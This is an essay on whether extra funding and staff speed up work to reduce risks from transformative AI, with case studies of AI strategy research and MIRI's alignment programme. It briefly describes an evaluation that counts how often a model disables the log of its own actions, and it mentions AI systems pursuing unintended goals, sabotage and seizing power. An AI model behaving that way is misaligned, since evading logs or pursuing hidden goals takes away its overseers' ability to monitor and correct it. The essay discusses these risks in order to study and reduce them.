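# Whether more people and money speed up work on making transformative AI go well

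## What it would mean for this work to scale

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One system that outperforms people at almost every task would meet this definition, as would thousands of narrower systems that together did most of an economy's research and office work.

Some researchers worry that training could produce a transformative AI system that works towards goals its developers never intended, and that people could lose the ability to correct it or switch it off. They also worry that terrorists or hostile states could use AI to design pathogens or break into power grids and hospitals, and that a government or company could use it to seize power permanently. Competition makes all of these dangers worse, because a developer afraid of falling behind has a reason to skip precautions.

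Work to reduce these risks is broadly either technical or strategic. Technical work is research and engineering on AI systems themselves, to make them safe or to test whether they are. For example, an engineer might build a simulated office network where a model can disable the log of its own actions, run the model through it a thousand times, and count how often it disables the log. Strategic work is research on which risks matter, in what order, and what governments, companies and funders should do. It includes AI governance research. For example, a strategic researcher might try to find out whether two rival states could check each other's compliance with a limit on the computing power used for training. This would involve working out which chips inspectors would have to count, what a cheating state could hide, and how much hidden computing power would matter.

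Work scales if more people or money produce more progress. If it scales proportionally, four times the input gives four times the progress. The logging test probably scales well, since a second engineer can build a second test. The verification question may not, because ten analysts reading the same treaties might not reach an answer much sooner than two.

### Inputs, output, progress and risk

The inputs to this work are people, money and computing power. Head counts are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. Money hires people and rents computers, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure what research effort yields, point out that doubling the spending need not double the effective input, because heavy spending can push up the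 price of whatever it buys. The newest recruit may also be less productive than the average researcher. Head counts also depend on who is counted as part of the field. In a young field, a narrow definition can show much faster growth than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

One way to measure growth in research effort is to weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this method to AI research, using three inputs: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running models that help with the research. If a laboratory spends half its budget on staff and half on computing power for experiments, then expanding its staff by 10% and its experimental computing by 50% in a year increases its research effort by 30%.

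Output is what people and money visibly produce, such as papers, tests, software or draft policies. Progress on the problem is distinct from output. It means people now know or can do something they could not before. Lower risk is a further step and means the chance of disaster has actually fallen.

Each of these can rise without the next one rising. A large grant may raise salaries without adding a researcher. Twice as many papers may mean twice as many variations on an easy question. A team may find a reliable way to catch models that tamper with their logs, and AI companies may ignore it, or may adopt it and then feel free to release a more capable system sooner, so that the danger falls by less than the progress would suggest. In strategy work, a legislature may pass a rule on verification but fund no inspectors. Most of the available evidence concerns inputs and output. Direct evidence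 is scarcest for the last step, the reduction in danger, because the disasters this work is meant to prevent have not happened and nobody can count how many a piece of research averted.

### The research production function

Economists who study growth have a compact way of writing down how the pace of discovery depends on the number of people looking. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the equation and the meaning of its exponents. With a constant added, it reads:

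dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the progress made so far on a problem, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. L is the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) sets how much progress a given effort yields in the field.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well simultaneous efforts add up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is between 0 and 1, the pace less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If it is 0, extra researchers add nothing. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help, as a new instrument or method does. If it is negative, new discoveries get harder because the easy ones have already been made. If it is 0, past discoveries have no effect on the pace.

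If φ = 0 and solving a problem takes a fixed amount of progress, the time needed is that amount divided by θ · L^λ, so having four times as many researchers divides the time by 4^λ. They finish in a quarter of the time if λ = 1, half the time if λ = 0.5, and the same time if λ = 0. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, says that researchers "stack" when their efforts add up as in the λ = 1 case. A different value of φ would make the job longer or shorter, but the ratio between the two times would stay the same as long as each team's size is constant.

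The average return in this formula also differs from the marginal return, which is the progress gained from one more person or dollar. Under the formula, the marginal researcher contributes λ times as much as the average researcher. If λ is 0.5, the 201st person to join a field adds about half as much as the average of the existing 200. A donor choosing where to send the next grant needs to know the marginal return, but a record of past achievements is mostly evidence about the average.

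Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of λ from the growth literature and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, four times the researchers would still need 76% of the original time. The figure should not be applied directly to AI safety. Estimates are higher in studies that measure research input by labour and lower in those that look only at rich countries, and none of the studies looked at a small field tackling a new problem. Erdil and colleagues are more pessimistic about estimating λ. They find that often no available measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than the assumption that λ is zero. That may be due more to thin data than to how research works, but it is a reason to distrust precise values.

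### Serial time

The equation treats research as a flow and leaves out steps that must happen in order. In much real work, one experiment's result determines which experiment to run next, or a pilot inspection scheme has to run for a year, which can't be shortened by adding people. Serial time is the time a problem needs, however many people are available, because each step must wait for the one before.

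Suppose half of a project must be done in sequence and the other half can be split evenly among any number of people. With four times as many people, the second half takes a quarter as long, so the whole project takes 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the original time. Ten times as many people would bring it to 55%, and no number of people could bring it below 50%. The same arithmetic, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, gives the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program.

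The two obstacles compound, as the following figures show. All of them assume four times the researchers and φ = 0.

| λ | Time needed if all the work can run in parallel | Time needed if half the work is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 88% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Duplication and serial time look much the same from outside, because in both cases people join and the finishing date barely moves. Better coordination can reduce duplication, for instance by having teams pursue different approaches, but the main remedy for serial time is to start early. This makes a researcher hired this year more valuable than one hired in three years.

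### Eighteen times the researchers

Computer chips provide an unusually long record of what happens as a research field grows. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

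The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures chip research by spending rather than headcount. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divides each year's total by the average income of university-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. An advantage of this measure is that less talented recruits, who earn less, count for less. Between 1971 and 2014 this effective number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at roughly 35% a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

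The decline is large in every version, but its exact size depends on which spending is counted. It was 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader measure. They acknowledge that missing some of the early spending would exaggerate the rise in spending, so they took care to include firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

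Chip researchers achieved a good deal over the period, when density doubled some 21 times, but 18 times the effort did not produce 18 times the growth rate. Because that rate is a percentage, each doubling counts as the same amount of progress, although the latest one added vastly more transistors than the first. Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Jones's figures, put into the equation above, give a φ of about 0.8 for chips, which means that past discoveries helped later researchers when progress is measured by the number of transistors. For the American economy as a whole he puts φ at about −2, so there even absolute gains have become harder. Work on AI risk has no measure like a transistor count, so any claim that it is slowing down or speeding up will depend a good deal on the unit chosen.

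The chip study cannot be used to estimate λ either, because its calculation assumes λ = 1 and attributes the whole decline to ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that duplication and a shortage of talent would certainly be a problem if someone tried to double a field's research within a year, but should matter less when growth is gradual. The return on funding in a field may therefore depend on how quickly the funding grows.

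Medicine, another of their cases, shows that research activity can grow much faster than its benefits. Between 1975 and 2006, the yearly number of publications on cancer grew 3.5-fold and the number on clinical trials grew 14-fold, but the years of life saved by falling cancer mortality showed no large trend. The gain per clinical-trial publication fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006, though it had been rising before the mid-1980s. A field can apparently become more productive for a while before it becomes less so, and AI safety is so young that nobody can be sure which phase it is in.

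### Adding people to a team

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he described what happens inside a project when new people arrive, which national statistics do not show. His conclusion became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks gives the example of three programmers who have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months, and who reach the first monthly milestone a month late. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced programmers spends the third month training them, which uses three person-months that weren't in the plan. The other two programmers continue the original work, leaving seven person-months to do. The team must also split the job five ways instead of three, throw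 away some finished work and test for longer. Brooks reckons that the product arrives as late as it would have if nobody had been added.

New workers add communication time as well as training time. If everyone on a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to three pairs for a team of three, 45 for a team of ten, and 1,225 for a team of fifty. Training time grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, while communication time grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

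Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it concerns projects that are already late, where newcomers have no time to make up for the time spent training them. He also warned that a small team, however good, is too slow for a sufficiently large job. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks calculated that ten programmers, each seven times as productive as an ordinary one, would still have needed ten years to build it, even if easier communication made them another seven times as productive. By then the product might have been obsolete.

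Team size may also affect the kind of result. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, using a disruption index based on how later authors cite a work. Those who cite it without the earlier work it built on treat it as a fresh start, while those who cite both treat it as a continuation. The index is the first group's share minus the second's, and runs from −1 (pure development) to 1 (pure disruption).

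*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 preprint by Wu, Wang and Evans that used a somewhat smaller dataset, found that disruption fell steadily with each added team member. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, usually one that extended ideas already prominent. To check whether large teams simply take on different subjects, Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the content of their papers. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The sociologist John Walsh notes in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* that the effect already appears between one and ten people, so it doesn't depend on giant collaborations.

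This pattern may not apply to AI. It did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database of journal articles did not cover. Funding small teams also doesn't seem to be enough to produce disruptive work. Among papers that acknowledged money from several large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants write proposals to please them, or because funded teams are tied to a plan.

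The measure is now in dispute. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply to Huang and Xie, who argue that the index depends on the length of a paper's reference list and who find, with an alternative measure, that large teams are more disruptive. Using 9.4 million journal articles, Lin, Yang and Wu found that papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers with equally long reference lists to fall among the most developmental 5%. That is a fair answer to the objection about reference lists. But Wu is defending his own earlier result, and the test supports only his claim that large teams develop science, not his claim that small teams disrupt it.

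### Production lines, startups and absorptive capacity

Despite that doubt, the contrast is useful for thinking about how to organise research. A production-line organisation splits research into specified, repeatable tasks that many trained people can do in parallel. A startup-style organisation is a small team that changes course often as it searches for an approach that works, and grows once it has found one. An earlier comparison with business appears in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), which likens discoveries that small teams make and large teams develop to startups that established companies buy.

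A production line should have a λ near 1 until it runs out of tasks, so its next hire should be worth almost as much as its last. In a search for a new approach, enlarging a team may add little, and the money may be better spent on more teams. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, concludes in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should behave like venture capitalists, backing many small and largely disconnected efforts and expecting most of them to fail. This advice assumes there are enough people with separate ideas to fund.

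Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money or staff that a field or organisation can put to good use in a given period. Brooks's three programmers could take on two newcomers only by giving up a third of their own working time for a month. A whole field faces a similar limit, because somebody has to judge the applicants, supervise the recruits and run the new organisations. *Scalably using labour*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists claims that vetting, management and organisational capacity are among the movement's main bottlenecks. These claims are participants' opinions, not measurements. If they are right, a field that is short of managers can have almost no use for new money this year but be able to use a great deal of it in five years, provided that some of the money goes into developing managers.

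### The choice of cases

Whether work on AI risk scales is partly an empirical question, and eight cases have enough of a record to compare inputs with outputs. They differ in the kind of work and in which input grew. AI strategy research since 2017 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's alignment theory are the most likely examples of work that is hard to speed up by adding people. Genome sequencing, together with the testing of AI systems, is the example of a production line, and three young AI safety organisations, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Goodfire, are the example of a startup. The training programme MATS bears on the supply of people in a field that is still small. Grant programmes from the FTX Future Fund to the Alignment Project, and the Anthropic and OpenAI windfalls of 2026, bear on the supply of money. The last case is paying for computing power instead of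 staff to do research.

None of these is a controlled experiment, because nobody assigned money or researchers at random. Funders gave to groups that already looked promising, so those groups' later results make funding look more effective than it was. Organisations that failed early also tend to leave few records. AI changed throughout the period too, so a safety team that doubled its staff also had better models to study and better tools to study them with, and no identical team stayed the same size for comparison.

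## AI strategy research since 2017

In September 2017, Carrick Flynn argued in a post on the EA Forum that AI strategy research could not yet use most of the talented people who wanted to join it. At the time, he managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year.

### Flynn's argument

Flynn began with the questions that a strategy for advanced AI depends on: whether one power or several will control it, how rival states could avoid an arms race, and how openly researchers should publish. The answers affect one another, and researchers had no agreed concepts or methods for finding them.

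Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on his draft, supplied one of his examples. It was the question of how AI could plausibly develop and how policy should differ between the scenarios. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or it might jump from its 2017 abilities to outperforming people at nearly everything. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each written about this, but they had different views and struggled to explain them to one another. A lawyer drafting rules on AI would need a good list of scenarios to know what sort of future to draft them for, and a researcher could use the list to say, for example, that a policy would help in two scenarios but not in a third.

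Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for turning such a question into clearer ones that other people can study. He thought very few people could do it. He had tried and failed, and had watched people he considered much cleverer struggle. It seemed to be a particular aptitude, only weakly related to other talents, and the only good sign that someone had it was past success at this kind of research. That made recruiting very hard, because an institute couldn't identify promising beginners.

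Flynn thought everyone else had to wait for these few people. It was premature, in his view, to campaign for measures such as a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents, because laws are hard to reverse. He considered it safe to recommend only that governments fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that they should also fund joint research projects in neutral countries.

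A lack of institutional capacity was a smaller bottleneck that made the main one worse. FHI alone had to fill four operations posts within a few months, and a shortage of managers and administrators made it harder to build research groups that newcomers could join. One reviewer of Flynn's draft saw a circular problem, in which the field badly needed new institutions but nobody could know which ones to build before answering more of the basic questions.

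So Flynn advised most people to prepare outside the field by studying law, politics or economics and building careers in government or technology companies. He also advised them to be ready to act quickly once the direction was clear, because the time to act might be short. He made exceptions for experienced managers and for specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations and forecasting, because the field could use them immediately.

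In terms of the research production function, Flynn thought λ was close to 0 for disentanglement, at least if recruits lacked the aptitude for it, and much higher for the work that would follow. He also thought disentanglement had to come first, which adds serial time. If he was right, the field should be able to absorb many more people as the conceptual work advances. He expected each good contribution to create jobs for dozens or hundreds of people.

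Some of Flynn's reviewers doubted the premise, disagreeing about how many well-defined questions were already available and how far answering them would get the field. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed. He gave no reason with the label, so we can't tell from it which steps he now rejects.

### The search for a use for many people

Flynn was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The movement as a whole was having the same difficulty. Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (October 2017), he said the movement had no "scalable use of a lot of people" for its most valuable goals.

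Beckstead contrasted effective altruism with Teach for America, which trains large numbers of talented people to teach in American schools. Some stay in teaching, and others learn enough about the system's problems to work on education policy. Everyone who joins has an obvious role. The nearest equivalent in effective altruism was taking a job and donating part of the salary. Beckstead did not think the movement needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy, or 2,000 on technical safety, and preferred to look for better uses of the people it already had.

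AI strategy was so hard to expand partly because somebody first had to work out what the jobs were. Teach for America didn't have this problem, because schools knew what a teacher's job was long before it began recruiting.

Lawsen (2019), in *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?*, took up Beckstead's remark and called the missing job "Task Y". People could usefully do Task Y without choosing their whole career around effective altruism, and they would be able to see the good they were doing. It would also be clearly effective and not become much less so as more people did it, which is close to proportional scaling. Lawsen had joined Teach First, the British version of Teach for America, and remembered that a commitment of only two years had attracted people who would otherwise never have considered teaching. He had no candidate for Task Y, and accepted a reader's suggestion that a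 list of smaller projects might do instead. Another reader concluded that no single task could suit a movement with such varied needs, but that narrower fields might each have scalable tasks.

In March 2019, two weeks after Lawsen, Jan Kulveit proposed that the movement reorganise by splitting large problems into parts, assigning a group to each part, and letting those groups split their parts further. For example, how to influence the long-term future depends partly on how predictable the world is, so one group could study only predictability. He thought there were thousands of such questions and tens of thousands of smaller ones beneath them. In AI governance, a core team could keep the most important problems and pass others to affiliated researchers and trainees.

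Kulveit acknowledged that some important tasks might be impossible to divide, that large structures are hard to steer, and that splitting problems without regard to priority would leave people working on obscure questions. He also said that nobody had a list of which groups to create, and that drawing one up would take real intellectual work, which sounds a lot like Flynn's disentanglement. The two differed mainly over how many people could do it. Kulveit saw no sign that newcomers were less able than the people who had built the existing organisations. He estimated that applicants for some jobs together spent years of work competing for the post, and thought that similar effort put into designing new structures would produce at least some good plans.

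### Learning from inside institutions

One reader of Flynn's post disputed its account of what kind of knowledge was missing. AI strategy depends on how governments, companies and academic communities behave, which are all complicated organisations. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that if ten clever effective altruists wrote a complete list of hypotheses about it, someone with years in medicine could show within minutes that most of the list was nonsense. If the same is true of governments and AI companies, strategy needs people who have worked inside them more than it needs gifted theorists.

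This changes how well the work scales, because a thousand people can take jobs in a thousand offices and learn how decisions are made there without getting in one another's way. Flynn also wanted people to enter government, but mainly so that they would be in position once theorists had found the right direction, whereas the reader thought they would help find it.

Other readers disagreed with the advice to wait. One suggested that trying policies and correcting them might work better, since governments can undo at least some mistakes. Another, who claimed inside knowledge of Washington, warned that officials would make AI policy whether or not strategists felt ready, and that whoever gave advice early would gain influence over later decisions. China had just published a national AI plan, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for an AI programme.

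The objection about institutions seems strongest for questions about how an organisation will respond, such as whether a ministry could enforce an inspection scheme. It is weaker for Garfinkel's question, because no official has lived through a transition to transformative AI, so officials can't tell from experience which course AI will take. Strategy needs both kinds of knowledge, and Flynn probably underestimated how much of that knowledge many people could gather while the theorists were still at work.

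### New institutions and the end of FHI

In 2017 FHI was trying to build one of the first research groups dedicated to AI strategy. By 2019 it housed the Center for the Governance of AI, which had an extensive research agenda and a programme for outside affiliates. Flynn had hoped for this kind of progress, because an agenda lets people study questions that others have already untangled.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could not keep growing because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020. FHI's closing statement describes increasing administrative trouble with the faculty, which decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the phrase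 "gradual suffocation" from the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he also puts some of the responsibility on FHI, suggesting that it may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

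FHI's last four years are poor evidence on whether more strategy researchers would have helped, because it was not allowed to hire any. They do support Flynn's point about institutions, since they show that a group can have money on offer and good applicants and still be unable to grow. The governance centre avoided this by becoming independent, as The Decoder also reports.

Many more people now do governance research than the few Flynn knew in 2017. More than 100 contributors, representing 33 countries and several intergovernmental bodies, produced the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of what advanced AI can do. Summarising evidence is easy to divide by topic, so a team this large can work on it productively.

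Research on the broadest questions remains a much smaller field. The best-known new organisation doing it is Forethought, a non-profit led by the philosopher Will MacAskill with Tom Davidson and Max Dalton. Its funding appeal for 2026, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, reports that Forethought published over 20 papers in its first year and raised $5.2 million in twelve months. In the appeal, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes Forethought as a spiritual successor to FHI and to a former research team at Open Philanthropy. Forethought expected to hire at least three more researchers, so even a well-funded group of this kind was growing by a few people at a time.

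### From grand challenges to projects

Forethought's work is a fairly direct test of whether strategy research turns complicated questions into work that others can take on. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the possibility that AI will replace human researchers. The world's total research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total effort would grow far faster, and a century of technological progress might take less than a decade.

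MacAskill and Moorhouse then divide the consequences into "grand challenges". These include new weapons, seizures of power by AI systems or by people, disputes over resources in space, and AI systems whose own welfare matters. For each challenge, they ask whether people can leave it to a safe future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that people should start now on problems that will arrive before it can help, and on solutions that will soon become impossible. An agreement to share power, for instance, may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will come out ahead.

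This is disentanglement in Flynn's sense. The question "How should humanity prepare?" has no obvious starting point, but a specialist in space law can work on who may claim resources beyond Earth. The paper suggests early work on a legal framework for such claims, AI tools for collective decision-making, and institutions to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

In March 2026, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* listed eight projects, several of which develop these suggestions. The table separates the parts of each project that many people could share from the parts that seem to need unusual judgement or standing. The division is an inference from the project descriptions.

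| Project | Work many people could share | What still depends on a few |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the character of AI systems | Testing models against their developers' published rules | Deciding how AI should behave, for example when a legal request would help someone seize power |
| Automating broad strategic research | Writing and rating examples of arguments | Recognising good strategic reasoning |
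| Checking AI systems for sabotage | Running audits for hidden loyalties | Credibility with national security officials |
| Making deals with AI systems that may have harmful goals | Legal work and holding payments in trust | Deciding what to offer, and earning a reputation for keeping promises |
| Tools for better public reasoning | Building software that scores public figures' past claims | Choosing what is safe to reveal |
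| Tools for coordination | Building negotiation and verification software | Persuading rivals to rely on it |
| An institute for space governance | Legal and policy analysis | Judging whether space will matter early enough |
| A coalition of AI researchers who would act together | Recruiting members and collecting pledges | Influential founders, and the choice of red lines |

Engineers, lawyers and policy analysts already know how to do most of the work in the middle column. That supports Flynn's prediction that conceptual work would open up other work. It also partly supports the reader who wanted experience from inside institutions, since Forethought thinks a former AI researcher would suit the coalition and people with a national security background would be especially valuable for the sabotage checks.

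The number of policy ideas has grown too, and researchers can produce them faster than they can decide which ones deserve attention. Flynn made four recommendations in 2017, one of them tentative. Forethought now has seven for space alone, including close inspection of everything launched beyond Earth's orbit and a moratorium on travel to other stars. It calls them only tentatively promising, and it is much less confident that space governance matters now than it is about the other items on its list.

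So far, though, most of the eight projects still need someone outside Forethought to take them on. When the list came out, Forethought was working on two of them, AI character and space governance. Its six-month fellowship on space had three full-time scholars, plus the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for support and further research. That one grand challenge therefore created four or five jobs, whereas Flynn had imagined a single advance creating dozens or hundreds. The projects mostly need founders, who have to hire a team, win trust and choose its first tasks before many others can join.

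### Choosing the questions

Ranking the questions has proved harder to divide among people than working on each one. Forethought says its staff disagree somewhat about which projects belong on the list and in what order. Much like Flynn, it says that good judgement in strategic reasoning is rare, correct answers are hard to establish, and there are few examples of excellent work to learn from. It suggests asking graduate students in subjects like philosophy to rate arguments, which would spread some of the judging across more people, but someone with good judgement would still have to assess the ratings.

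Garfinkel's question also remains open. Another Forethought paper examines whether AI that automates AI research would make progress accelerate by itself. Serhat, a reader commenting on Forethought's funding appeal, points out that the paper's estimate of the return on research effort, a crucial quantity, runs from 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration lies within that range. Eight years of strategy research have made it much clearer what the answer depends on, but have not settled which kind of future to prepare for.

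Serhat also asks what verifiable result would show that such research is working, since publications and podcast audiences don't prove that any danger has fallen. This is a fair criticism of the claim that strategy research reduces risk, but it is weaker against Flynn's narrower prediction, which should be judged by whether others take up the research. Forethought says that its research led to the creation of a venture capital fund for AI safety and was a main influence on a new ranking of problems by 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation behind the Beckstead interview. The safety researcher Ethan Perez writes on the same page that Forethought's work led him and some of his collaborators to several areas they had not considered or prioritised before. These accounts come from the organisation and a supporter, but they describe the effect Flynn hoped for, in which a few people's conceptual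 work gives others something to do.

More money can therefore help with most of the tasks in the middle column once someone has founded a team to do them. It helps less with choosing questions. For that work, Forethought considers failing to attract and keep the strongest people one of the most likely reasons it might fail. In August 2026, Forethought's *Careers* page was still advertising for researchers and for someone to help run its operations.

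## Alignment theory and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Alignment theory is the study of how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals people intend. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, which may produce a system with a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who use birth control. Theorists try to work out in advance when training would go wrong like this, and how a developer could prevent it in a system whose work people can no longer check.

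Much of this work, like Flynn's strategy research, begins before anyone has stated the problem clearly. Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, calls the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He refers readers to Flynn's essay for more on the idea. In his own example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about why infinity plus eight is still infinity, but a student today can avoid that confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

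Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and that the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of a decision-maker that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard models treat the decision-maker as separate from its environment, as a chess player is from the board. A real AI system would run on computers inside the world, would be much smaller than the world it had to model, and would have to reason about itself.

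### Hiring for a new programme

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its annual budget to rise from about $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019. It had previously planned to grow slowly to 13 to 17 researchers and stop there. Now it told donors that its ability to use more money well was roughly "linear in research personnel additions", and that it did not expect to run out of important work for skilled people.

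This confidence came from a new kind of research. According to Soares, MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only by adding an unusual type of mathematician, but the new directions were "more scalable in researcher hours" because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. The most ambitious direction was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent makes a long series of small adjustments and produces a system that is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally broadly useful method that produced systems people could understand from the start. Engineers would build software to test the theorists' intuitions. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) also described the new work as much easier to hire for.

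MIRI's *Fundraising Success* (2018) reports that 358 donors gave $2.5 million in a single campaign, twice its highest target, and that two thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, partly because it had received a favourable review of MIRI's work.

Hiring researchers with the money took longer. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes eight workshops for programmers that year, which led to one full-time hire, four interns and about ten people with good prospects of joining. MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine interns and about $300,000 on a new office, and raised the pay of staff who had been earning well below market rates. Three researchers joined in 2018. By December 2019, MIRI had made eight of its ten planned hires, and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI 2019).

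| Year | Spending | Hiring and direction of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | MIRI starts the new programme and plans about ten research hires |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Three researchers join |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Eight hires made since the plan, with a ninth to come |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Leaders lose hope in the new programme, and some staff leave |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | MIRI looks for better plans and does less alignment research |
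| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communication come first |

The research team had doubled in two years while spending nearly tripled, partly because of workshops, the office and higher pay. MIRI (2018) had forecast spending of $4.8 million for 2019, so growth cost more than its managers expected. Still, the institute came close to its hiring target, and a lack of people or money can't easily explain what happened next.

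### What the programme produced

MIRI kept most of the new research secret, so outsiders have little to judge it by. They can roughly compare expectations with results for MIRI's older theoretical work. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, predicted how much progress each of its five areas would make in 2018, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. The published results met his prediction in two areas and fell short in three. MIRI warned against using these scores to measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of the year's research private than Garrabrant expected.

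At the end of 2019, Soares said the new programme was moving more slowly than he had expected. He felt a little less confused every week. For instance, he and his colleagues would notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time on this groundwork, but he expected exciting results soon.

A year later he had given up on it as MIRI's main project, writing in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. They had also come to think they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built AI that could match people at most tasks. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the programme,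 and others began looking for something new.

The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year came from very small groups. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among your hypotheses. MIRI cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative, so this is only weak evidence that small groups did better than the larger engineering effort.

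We can learn more from the failure about how hard it is to choose a direction than about the value of extra staff. If the theory behind the programme was wrong, the new engineers may have helped MIRI find that out sooner, which would be a return on the money. If the theory was right and MIRI carried it out badly, a different team might have succeeded. Soares is unsure which of these happened, so we can't use MIRI's experience to estimate λ, even roughly. But it does show that a research group can report that its work has become scalable, double in size, and then conclude within three years that it was scaling the wrong thing.

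### The turn to policy

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. It kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022, without trying to expand it. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organization changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

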